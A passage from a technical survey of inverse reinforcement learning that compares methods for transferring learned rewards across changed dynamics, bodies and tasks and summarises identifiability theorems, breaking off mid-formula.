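The old rewards were useful well beyond the region the demonstrations covered, and BC-IRL's rewards were useful further out than AIRL's. The coverage of the demonstrations seems to matter more than their number, since adding more of the same kind made little difference. In the largest cube, BC-IRL succeeded 69% of the time with five demonstrations and 76% with 100, while AIRL succeeded 42% of the time with five and 38% with 100.

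The task is always to reach the target, and the learner presumably receives the target's position as part of the state, much as the taxi model received the destination. The experiments therefore cover changed scenes and starting points, but they cover new goals only in the sense that someone supplies a different target position.

### Rewards on abstracted states

A state-only reward can still depend on details specific to one body. For example, a running robot's joint angles differ when one of its legs doesn't work, even if the robot moves forward in much the same way. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) try to remove such details before learning the reward. Their method, TraIRL, uses demonstrations from at least two versions of a task, called sources, to learn a reward that is meant to work in another version for which it has no demonstrations.

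A single encoder network compresses the states of all the sources into a short list of numbers, the abstract state. A separate decoder for each source has to reconstruct the full state from it, so the encoder can drop whatever the decoders can fill in. A discriminator compares the expert's abstract states with the learner's, and the method fits a reward to the differences. For the ant, the abstract state depended most on the forward speed of the torso, which matters whichever legs work.

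The main experiment used two sources, each with 50 demonstrations of a two-legged half-cheetah running. The robot's rear leg was disabled in one source and its front leg in the other. The target was the unimpaired robot. Gui and Doshi also tried learning from one source at a time.

| Demonstrations from | Score, rear leg disabled | Score, front leg disabled | Score, no disability |
|---|---|---|---|
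| Rear leg disabled only | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled only | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| No disability only | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Both disabled versions | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

A reward learned from demonstrations on one version worked well on that version and badly on others. When the reward was learned from both disabled versions, a new policy reached 91% of the expert's score on a body that appeared in no demonstration, compared with 70% for the best of three earlier methods. On ants with new pairs of disabled legs, it reached 87% and 88%. So a new body may not require new demonstrations if the old ones are varied enough.

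The half-cheetah result needs some caution because it depends heavily on the weight of one penalty in the discriminator's training. Lowering the weight from 10 to 1 slightly improved the scores on both sources but cut the target score from 5,835 to 3,228. Someone who could measure performance only on the sources would have chosen 1, the worse weight for the target. Gui and Doshi also give the target score of their standard configuration as 4,746 when discussing another setting. That score would be only slightly higher than the best earlier method's 4,513.

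Gui and Doshi also prove a condition for transfer, which is that an expert in the target visits abstract states about as often as the source experts did, and that the learner has matched those source experts. The first part can't be checked without a target expert, so they had to assume one to measure it. Their definition of a transferable reward compares the target expert with a policy trained in the source, so the proof doesn't directly cover a policy trained on the reward in the target.

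Transfer can fail when the sources leave out something the target needs. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source ants but was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL scored 152, compared with the expert's 1,655, and the three earlier methods scored between 131 and 169. Retraining the encoder with a single demonstration from the target raised TraIRL's score to 1,397. The new demonstration helped greatly even though only the dynamics, and not the aim, had changed.

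A single demonstration also helped when TraIRL transferred a reward from ants to the half-cheetah, whose state has 17 numbers instead of 27. TraIRL reached 84% of the expert's score with the demonstration and 75% without it. Without the demonstration, somebody had to specify that success meant a high forward speed, which is most of what a reward for running has to capture.

AIRL, BC-IRL and TraIRL all rely on the old and new tasks sharing an aim, such as getting to the target or running forwards. Gui and Doshi came closest to changing that aim. They learned a reward from a simulated robot feeding a disabled person, with and without tremors, and used it to train a new policy for scratching an itch. Both tasks involve moving the end of the arm to a precise spot, but the spots differ. With the learned reward alone, the new policy scored −20.1, no better than the −19.6 of an earlier method, while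 the expert scored −1.2. The policy's score rose to −3.8 only after the researchers added a bonus for reaching the new goal, which they had to define themselves.

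## Learning across many tasks to need fewer demonstrations, 2017 to 2026

The reward that Gui and Doshi's robot learned from feeding a person did not help it scratch an itch. A short probability calculation shows when demonstrations of one task can help with another and when they cannot, whatever algorithm is used.

### What one task reveals about another

Suppose a learner has demonstrations D_A of task A and needs the reward R_B of task B. The probability it should give to each possible R_B is

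p(R_B | D_A) = ∫ p(R_B | R_A) p(R_A | D_A) dR_A,

provided the demonstrations bear on task B only through the reward of task A. Ordinary IRL supplies p(R_A | D_A), which is how probable each reward for A is after the demonstrations. The other factor, p(R_B | R_A), is the link between the tasks. It gives the probability of each reward for B if one already knew the reward for A.

If the two rewards are independent beforehand, p(R_B | R_A) is simply p(R_B). It no longer depends on R_A, so it moves outside the integral, and what remains inside adds up to 1. The result is

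p(R_B | D_A) = p(R_B).

A thousand demonstrations of A would then tell the learner nothing about B.

A robot might have to put away plates and bowls in a kitchen with three cupboards. The demonstrations show clearly that plates go in the left cupboard, but they include no bowls.

| What the robot has to go on | Bowls go left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate demonstrations, no link | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
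| Plate demonstrations, and plates and bowls share a cupboard with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No link, plus a fragment of a bowl demonstration that rules out the right cupboard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The link, plus the same fragment | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

More plate demonstrations can't raise the 0.80, because the remaining doubt is about the link. In the last two rows, the same fragment leaves one robot guessing between two cupboards and the other nearly certain, which shows how a link reduces the need for demonstrations. The link can also cause mistakes. A household that keeps its bowls in the middle cupboard would have to correct a robot that confidently opened the left one.

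When only the dynamics change, R_B equals R_A, so the only remaining uncertainty is about R_A itself, and well-chosen demonstrations can reduce it. The method of Villin and colleagues first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations in the dynamics where they will most reduce the uncertainty. They prove that, when the goal stays the same, the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics grows at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics are available.

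When the goal changes, the link between tasks has to come from somewhere else. Gleave and Habryka (2018) also point out, in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that if the rewards of several tasks are unrelated, no approach can do better than running a single-task method on each.

### A shared prior

The formal version is older. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, consider M tasks whose rewards all come from a prior φ. If φ is fixed, the result splits into one factor for each task. Leaving out the policies, which they infer as well, it is

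φ(R₁, …, R_M | D₁, …, D_M) = φ(R₁ | D₁) × … × φ(R_M | D_M),

so each reward depends only on that task's own demonstrations. Their remedy is to treat φ as unknown too and to learn it from all the tasks together. If nine recordings show nine sorts of dishes going into the left cupboard, the learner infers that this household favours the left cupboard, and starts on the tenth sort with that expectation.

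They tested this on small random worlds with a single 50-step demonstration of each task. As the number of tasks grew, the method increasingly outperformed one that learned without a shared prior, while a method that assumed one common reward for all the demonstrations slowly got worse. Every task still needed its own demonstration, and the learner needed the dynamics. Gleave and Habryka add that the calculation becomes intractable even for worlds of moderate size.

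They link the tasks much more simply, by running maximum causal entropy IRL on every task and adding a penalty, ½λ‖θ_i − θ̄‖², for the distance between a task's reward weights θ_i and the average θ̄ over all tasks. The test world is a nine-by-nine grid whose squares contain dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. The learner has to find a reward for each square without knowing what it contains. Three simulated experts differ only in which precious metals they like. Expert A likes silver, expert B likes gold, and the third likes both. The learner receives 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and between 0 and 100 from the one whose reward it has to learn.

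With two demonstrations from the target expert, the learner found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run it needed only one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 in its best run. With no demonstrations from the target expert, every method failed on both A and B.

The learner fails on expert A because, without demonstrations from A, the penalty alone sets A's weights to the average of the other two experts' weights. That average is 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver, while A's true weights are 0 for gold and 1 for silver, so the learner would go for gold instead of silver. For the expert who likes both metals, the average of A's and B's weights is 0.5 for each, which happens to be the right preference. The old demonstrations were enough for a new goal only when it lay midway between the old goals.

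Gleave and Habryka also tried to extend the approach to simulated robots by learning a good starting point for AIRL's reward network. But AIRL itself did badly on their varied versions of standard robot tasks, even with plenty of demonstrations for a single task. They suspect that it performs poorly when there are several quite different ways to behave optimally.

### A demonstration only when the agent gets it wrong

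For many tasks, only part of what the designer wants is easy to state. In an example from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a designer can easily write a reward for a self-driving car to complete a parallel park, but may forget that a good driver does not box in the neighbouring cars. The paper writes the full reward for a task as θ* + R, where R is the stated reward for that task and θ* is the person's general preferences, which are the same in every task. The agent knows R and has to learn θ*.

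For each new task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is within ε of the best, the person accepts it and demonstrates nothing. Otherwise the person is surprised and shows the right behaviour. The agent keeps a region of possible values for θ*, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and always acts as if the truth lay at its centre c. Write μ_H for the discounted state visits of the person's policy and μ_A for those of the agent's. A surprise means that

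(θ* + R)·(μ_H − μ_A) > ε.

But the agent chose its policy because it was best for c + R, so

(c + R)·(μ_H − μ_A) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves

(θ* − c)·(μ_H − μ_A) > ε.

The true θ* therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, and carries on. Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and values very close to θ* always survive, so the surprises must come to an end. Their total number is at most

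2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is one less than the number of states. With 11 states and a tolerance of 0.1 the bound is about 1,065. That is a lot for so small a world, but it covers every task the agent will ever meet, even if an adversary picks them. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε), so the worst case can't be made small for a large world.

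An agent that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. It can set R so that the person's best action in each state shows whether θ* there is above or below some value, which halves the range of possible values in every state at once. The number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Four demonstrations are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.1. Each demonstration has to show what the person would do from every state, which is more than a single recording shows. In a version for ordinary recordings, the person starts from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it.

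After the last surprise, a new task needs no demonstration, which is an exception to the claim that IRL needs new demonstrations for each task. Like the taxi model, it depends on someone stating the new goal, because the subtraction above works only if R is known.

### Rewards built from shared parts

Tasks may also share pieces of their rewards. A household robot should avoid breaking glasses both when it loads the dishwasher and when it lays the table. In 2018, Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the reward weights of task t as

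θ_t = L s_t,

where the columns of L are reward components common to all tasks and the short list s_t states how much of each component the task uses. Most entries of s_t should be zero. Tasks arrive one after another. For each, the algorithm runs maximum entropy IRL on the new demonstrations, finds the s_t that best reproduces the result from the components, and then adjusts the components. It never has to train on earlier tasks again.

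One test world was a grid of 32 by 32 squares with coloured objects, where each of 100 tasks had its own rewards for some of the colours. The learner saw 217 features. If each component captured the surroundings of one colour, five numbers would be enough to describe a new task. The learned components were close to this. For instance, one captured orange objects and another captured green and yellow objects together. The other world was a motorway with 100 drivers who differed in their preferred lane and speed.

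After enough tasks, the shared components gave more accurate rewards than maximum entropy IRL alone, with little extra computation. Each task on the grid took 17 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for a stronger single-task method. The new algorithm also slightly outperformed that method if it refitted s_t at the end. Learning later tasks also improved the rewards for earlier ones. But Mendez and colleagues gave every learner the same number of demonstrations per task, 32 on the grid and 256 on the motorway, so their results show better rewards from a fixed number of demonstrations. The results suggest that fewer demonstrations might be enough, but Mendez and colleagues did not measure how many fewer.

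Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to people whose preferences differ, such as commuters who have to find new routes when a train line closes. Their shared components describe choices instead of rewards, so researchers can check the assumption against recorded behaviour. A commuter need not have visited every station if others with overlapping preferences have. The slow step, turning behaviour into rewards, runs once for each component instead of once for each person, which made the method up to 13 times as fast as a single-task one with 128 tasks. The method still needs some recorded trips from each new commuter to fit that person's weights, and it needs a model of the changed network to predict the new routes.

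### Learning to learn from one demonstration

Researchers can also train a system on many tasks so that it learns the next one quickly, which is the aim of meta-learning. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a starting point θ for the reward network from which a single update on a few demonstrations gives a good reward. They split each training task's demonstrations into two groups. The first group produces the update,

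φ_T = θ − α∇L_T(θ; first group),

where L_T is the maximum entropy loss on task T and α the size of the step. The second group judges the result, and training changes θ to minimise the sum of L_T(φ_T; second group) over all tasks.

Learning a good starting point for a reward network is different from learning one reward that does reasonably well on every task. If half the tasks are to reach a red flag and half to reach a blue one, the best single reward gives both flags the same value. A good starting point may do the same, but its network already distinguishes flags from grass and walls, so one demonstration is enough to train it to give the correct flag a higher reward.

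Xu and colleagues tested this on a navigation game where the learner sees only an image. Each task uses three of 100 pictured characters, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and some kinds of ground are better to walk on. After a few demonstrations in one arrangement, the learner had to produce a reward for another arrangement of the same three characters. With fewer than ten demonstrations, their method did about as well in the new arrangement as in the demonstrated one, and only slightly worse with characters that had appeared in no training task. Two other meta-learning methods memorised the demonstrated positions and did badly when the characters moved. Learning from scratch caught up with more demonstrations.

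The demonstrations in this test had to identify the goal, and the training had to prepare the network for a new scene. The method also needs training tasks from the same distribution as the new one, each with labelled demonstrations. It needs the dynamics as well, because each update requires solving a planning problem.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed the last two requirements. Their method, PEMIRL, adds to AIRL a short list of numbers m that describes the task. One network reads a demonstration and estimates m, and the reward network takes m as an additional input:

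f(s, a, s', m) = r(s, m) + γh(s', m) − h(s, m).

The system is not told which demonstrations belong to the same task. The reward network could ignore the task variable m and learn an average over all tasks, so the training objective includes a term that favours rewards producing behaviour from which m can be recovered. Without this term, the score in one maze test fell from −14.1 to −39.2.

For a new task, the user gives one demonstration, the first network turns it into m, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the resulting reward. When only the task changed, this method did not clearly outperform methods that copy a policy from one demonstration. It did better than they did when Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration, by moving the wall in the maze or disabling two of the ant's legs, as in the tests of AIRL.

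| Method, with one demonstration | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

AIRL could handle a moved wall when it had learned a single goal, but here it had to train on all the goals at once and learned an average of them. Videos from Yu and colleagues show the copied policy stuck at the wall, while the new policy goes round the other side to a target that no training task had used. The ant experiment is weaker evidence about new goals because it had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so the demonstration only had to show which of the two was wanted.

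PEMIRL thus reduces the target-task demonstrations to one, but it needs a lot of other data and simulation. In the maze, it needed demonstrations from 100 training tasks and about 32 million steps in their simulators. Training a policy for the new task then took another 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million for an agent given the true reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the idea to large populations of agents, where the reward also depends on how the whole population is distributed. It also infers the task from an expert's recorded behaviour.

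The demonstration of the new task can be poor. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) record how people or simulated agents behave in tasks whose rewards are already known, then train a network to predict the reward of any state from that behaviour. The behaviour can be clumsy, or consist of gestures that point out the goal without achieving it, as long as people behave the same way in the new task. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. It still needs some behaviour from the new task, as well as known rewards for the training tasks, which IRL was meant to make unnecessary.

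### A new robot task from two to 25 demonstrations

Meta-IRL assumes that the learner can practise in the training tasks as well as in the new one. Liu and Zhang argue that this is often unrealistic for robots. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms, but it cannot easily rebuild the rooms. Liu and Zhang compare the requirements of four approaches.

| Approach | Demonstrations of the target task | Demonstrations of other tasks | Practice in the target task | Practice in the other tasks |
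|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional IRL | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Few-shot imitation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta-IRL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and Zhang's setting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Their method, MPG, combines two rewards. The first comes from a discriminator that receives a whole demonstration τ and a single step, meaning a state and an action, and estimates the probability that an expert at τ's task would take that action in that state. It is trained to give a high score when the step comes from another demonstration of the same task, and a low score when it comes from a demonstration of a different task or from the learner's own attempts. By comparing many tasks this way, the discriminator learns which features of a demonstration identify its goal. It can then use a demonstration of the target task to determine which goal to reward.

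A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed far from anything an expert did. The second part of the reward is therefore a function p(s) that estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Nobody can measure this directly, so MPG fits p by making it as large as possible on the learner's states, subject to two conditions:

p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + ζ for every step the learner has taken, and p(s) = 0 for every expert state.

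Liu and Zhang borrow a picture of two objects joined by several chains. Pull them apart, and the shortest chain determines how far they can go. In the same way, the shortest route the learner has found back to the expert's states limits how large p can become. The full reward is

R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = d(s_t, a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})],

where d is the discriminator's score, λ is 100 and ζ is 0.001. A robot 30 steps away from the expert's states has p = 0.03. A step closer earns it 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and a step further away costs as much. Apart from discounting, this second term is potential shaping with Φ = −λp, so for a fixed p it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. MPG also adds to the expert states any state of the learner's that the discriminator is confident about, which extends p beyond the few demonstrations.

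The tests covered a maze, block stacking and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm. Starting positions changed between attempts, and in the arm tasks the positions of the table and objects did too. Besides the target-task demonstrations, MPG had 200 demonstrations of each related task. The maze and stacking had three related tasks each, and the arm had ten.

| Target task | Demonstrations of it | Success, best of nine other methods | Success, MPG |
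|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Block stacking | 25 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | 66.4% | 94.1% |
| Locking a door | 10 | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Unlocking a door | 5 | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Sliding a plate back | 5 | 35.5% | 63.9% |
| Opening a door | 2 | 50.2% | 97.0% |
| Pulling a lever | 25 | 52.2% | 93.2% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 10 | 69.0% | 90.5% |

MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best other method on each task. This comparison is demanding because the best other method differs from task to task. The strongest single alternative, a cloned policy that takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7%. Some results are uncertain because each comes from five runs. For locking a door, the 95% interval around MPG's score is 32 points either way, so its small lead there is weak evidence that it performs better.

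PEMIRL averaged only 11.0%, but this reflects how much training it needs more than its ability to learn from few demonstrations. It had to divide a fixed amount of training among all the tasks, and its policy, unlike those of the other methods, did not start from a clone of the demonstrations. DVD, an earlier discriminator that Liu and Zhang trained in advance and then left unchanged, averaged 14.6% because the policy learned to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

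The related tasks account for much of MPG's advantage. Without them, it did about as well in most tests as with the distance term alone. A handful seems to be enough, since block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four but not when it rose to eight. Some related tasks are very close to the target. Liu and Zhang drew the arm's related tasks from a pool that included closing a drawer and closing a door, and two of the target tasks were to open them. Demonstrations of the opposite goal can evidently help, provided that at least a couple of demonstrations show the current goal.

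More demonstrations of the target task still helped. Success at locking a door rose as their number went from five to 25. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and three standard methods averaged 70%. Liu and Zhang say MPG no longer had a clear advantage at that point. MPG mainly lets a robot's owner use existing demonstrations in place of many new ones, but the existing ones have to come from the same robot in the same kind of setting. MPG also needs millions of practice steps on the target task.

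MPG shares a limitation with GAIL. Liu and Zhang note that the reward cannot be used afterwards to train a new policy from scratch, because it is trained together with the original policy. Training a second policy for the same task requires repeating the whole procedure, although the old demonstrations can be reused.

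## Theorems on which rewards transfer, 2021 to 2026

AIRL's reward still worked after a maze's wall was moved, and TraIRL's worked on a robot with a different set of legs working, but each experiment covered only a few new environments. From 2021, researchers proved theorems about when a learned reward is guaranteed to work in a new environment and when it can't be relied on there. The first of these theorems assume unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state. If a reward can fail even then, more demonstrations from the same environment won't help.

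### All the rewards that fit a noisy expert

Cao and colleagues start from the maximum causal entropy expert, who prefers better actions but takes every action sometimes. They show that watching such an expert in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. The learner knows the dynamics T, the discount factor γ and the amount of noise λ in the expert's choices. The expert's policy is

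π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s').

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s').

The learner can observe π but not V, and V can be any function. For any V, the last line gives a reward R. If we put this R into the softened maximum that defines the value of a state, the terms for the next state cancel, leaving λ log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(V(s)/λ). This equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. With γ below 1, V is the only solution, so this reward produces exactly the observed policy.

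Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of the states, and changing them changes the reward by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

In practice, the learner can't tell whether the expert likes an action or likes what it leads to. Suppose a worker chooses between a training day and a day off, and receives a final payoff the next day that depends on the choice. Let d be how much more the worker enjoys the training day, and D how much larger the payoff is after it. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of choosing training is d + γD. A worker with γ = 0.9 who chooses training 80% of the time gives the learner one equation,

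d + 0.9D = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

In one solution, the worker enjoys training and expects nothing from it (d = 1.39, D = 0). In another, the worker dislikes training but wants the payoff (d = −1.73, D = 3.47). If the employer later also gives the payoff to workers who take a day off, the first worker will still choose training 80% of the time and the second only 15%.

### A second expert, or a deadline

The choices of a less patient colleague with the same preferences would determine both d and D. If the colleague has γ = 0.5 and chooses training half the time, then d + 0.5D = 0, and the only solution to both equations is d = −1.73 and D = 3.47.

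Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two noisy experts share a reward, and their dynamics or discount factors differ enough, then only one reward fits both, apart from an added constant. Marking the second expert's quantities with a tilde and subtracting one expert's equation from the other's removes the reward:

λ log(π(a | s)/π̃(a | s)) = γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s') − γ̃ Σ T̃(s' | s, a) Ṽ(s') − V(s) + Ṽ(s).

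This is one linear equation for each pair of state and action, and the only unknowns are the two experts' values. The environments differ enough if

w(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s') for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The equations then determine V up to a constant, and V determines the reward.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random world with 10 states and 5 actions, and gave the learner the experts' exact policies. Six runs with different starting guesses, using one expert with γ = 0.95, reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. When they added the policy of an expert with γ = 0.25, all six runs came close to the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

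Demonstrations from a single expert with a deadline can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. On the last move there is no future to consider, so the expert's choices show the immediate rewards, and the move before adds only one more step. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues (2021) to show when this works. The reward must stay the same over time, the learner must know any separate reward given at the end, and the possible paths must be varied enough. In the three-cell world, a noisy expert who starts in cell 1 and has three moves would meet Cao and colleagues' condition. The learner would need many such runs to estimate a separate policy for each number of moves remaining.

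### Checking whether a reward will work in a third environment

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check, since it refers to every possible w and w̃. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a contain the two experts' transition probabilities. They stack these rows for all actions into one matrix M₁₂. Two noisy experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if and only if

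rank M₁₂ = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. There are 2|S| unknown values, and the missing 1 is for the constant that no behaviour can reveal. In the three-cell world, an expert with the original buttons and another with the wires swapped give a rank of 5, exactly what is needed. Demonstrations with both wirings would therefore have prevented the mistake of rewarding the button instead of the cell.

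If only the discount factors differ, the test is whether the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank |S| − 1. The three cells pass with ordinary walls, where the rank is 2, and fail with bouncing walls, where it is 1. The same test determines whether one expert is enough to identify a reward known to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues had found that AIRL's condition, which requires all states to be linked, is not sufficient. In a world with a single action, all the states may be linked, but the expert makes no choices to learn from. To make the condition sufficient, Cao and colleagues added the requirement that either each action has one certain outcome or the actions are varied enough.

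Identifying the reward is more than a new task usually requires. A learner that wants to act in a third environment only needs every reward that fits the first two experts to give the right policy there. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when watching a third expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. In symbols,

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|,

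where M₁₂₃ is the corresponding matrix for all three. When the aim stays the same and the dynamics are known, one can therefore calculate whether a new environment needs a new demonstration. If the condition fails, some reward fits both old experts and leads to a worse policy in the new environment.

The difference matters in worlds with features that nobody controls, such as the weather. A shop owner may love sunshine, but no choice of stock can bring it about, so behaviour in any number of shops won't reveal the preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant in such worlds. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond the agent's control, because a bonus for sunshine then adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

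In experiments on a 400-state grid with random winds, the reward remained ambiguous with any number of experts, but four experts with different winds were enough for the learner to act optimally under new winds. Another experiment modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two versions of the model, with shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the learned reward still passed the test for transfer to a third version with shocks of 0.6. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, the two versions identified it exactly. These calculations used exact policies and dynamics, so they confirm the theorems but don't show how many demonstrations a real learner would need.

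### One expert and even slightly different dynamics

With demonstrations from only one environment, the guarantees are far weaker. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward R(s, a, s') to depend on the state the agent reaches as well as the state it leaves. An expert who plans ahead responds only to the average reward over the possible next states, so one can change the reward for individual outcomes freely as long as

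Σ T(s' | s, a) R₁(s, a, s') = Σ T(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s') for every s and a.

Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. If the probabilities in the new environment are 0.51 and 0.49, the same action gains an average of 20, which may outweigh everything the expert cared about. Using 100,000 instead would raise the gain to 2,000. The argument works for any difference in dynamics, however small, because some change to the reward always averages to zero under the old probabilities but not under the new ones. The reward for an outcome that never happened in the old environment can be anything.

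Skalse and Abate conclude that no model of the expert that is unaffected by such changes can guarantee the right optimal policy under different dynamics. This includes the perfect expert, the expert of Bayesian IRL and the maximum causal entropy expert. Letting the reward depend only on state and action does not restore the guarantee, because the learned reward could still include a shaping bonus averaged over the old dynamics, as it did with the swapped buttons.

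A change of discount factor causes a similar problem. A bonus of γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) cancels over a run discounted by γ₁. If the new agent discounts by γ₂, each arrival in a state s' leaves an uncancelled (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). With a large enough potential Φ, this remainder can outweigh the original reward, even when the discount factors are as close as 0.95 and 0.949.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards that fit the same expert can be. Their distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to a maximum of 1. Under any new dynamics, some rewards that fit the expert are at the maximum distance from each other. This result is about the worst reward an algorithm might return. Most algorithms prefer small or simple rewards and would be unlikely to return one with an arbitrary value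 of 1,000 in it, but the demonstrations don't rule it out.

Changing only the starting state is harmless in theory, because a policy that is optimal everywhere stays optimal wherever the agent begins. The proof assumes that the learner has access to the expert's behaviour in every state. Szot and colleagues tested AIRL with only four demonstrations in a square, which left out most states, and its reward failed for new starting points.

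### When the model of the expert is wrong

People don't plan perfectly, and their mistakes don't follow a simple formula. So Skalse and Abate also asked how far an expert can depart from the assumed model before the learner draws wrong conclusions, even in the environment where it learned. Their answers differ considerably between the three standard models, assuming the learner knows the expert's behaviour exactly.

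| Model the learner assumes | When the learned reward still gives the right optimal policy | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | Never guaranteed if the model is wrong | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*) | The expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only the amount of noise is wrong |
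| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the amount of noise is wrong |

The second model, which Bayesian IRL uses, tolerates the most error about the expert's behavior while still recovering the optimal policy. A learner using this model treats the expert's most frequent action as the best one, so it gets the policy right even if it misjudges how much worse the other actions are. A maximum causal entropy expert values keeping options open, so its most frequent action is not always optimal.

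None of the models guarantees the right optimal policy if the learner has the wrong dynamics or discount factor for the expert. Errors in the discount factor are a practical worry because researchers often choose its value rather arbitrarily. In the training example, a learner that took the colleague's discount factor to be 0.6 instead of 0.5 would get D = 4.62 and d = −2.77. It would then predict that the worker chooses training 6% of the time after the rule change, when the true figure is 15%. This mistake is tolerable because the learner still correctly predicts that the worker will usually take the day off, but there is no general guarantee that such mistakes will be tolerable.

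Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Their proof relies on rewards that are almost the same everywhere, for which the expert acts nearly at random. They consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them, which would make the result less alarming.

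### Approximate transfer from real demonstrations

A real learner has only a finite set of recordings, so its reward will fit the experts' behavior only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that Rolland and colleagues' test can then be badly misleading. Its example has two states, and only the second has a reward. The first expert's actions have no effect on the next state, and the second expert's actions have almost none. Both experts therefore act almost at random, which approximately fits both the true reward and its exact opposite. The rank condition still holds because the second expert has a tiny amount of control. But in a new environment where actions do affect the next state, an agent trained on the opposite reward usually leaves the rewarded state when it has the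 choice.

The remedy is to measure how much the environments differ, not only check that they do. The rewards consistent with one expert's behaviour form a flat space, like a line or a plane, and the true reward lies where the two experts' spaces cross. If the spaces cross at a narrow angle, a small error in either moves the crossing point a long way, as happens when a navigator finds a ship's position from the directions of two lighthouses.

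Let θ₂ be the second principal angle between the two spaces. (The first is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants.) Suppose the experts come within ε̂ of the best possible value under the learned reward, including a bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics at all, comes within

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

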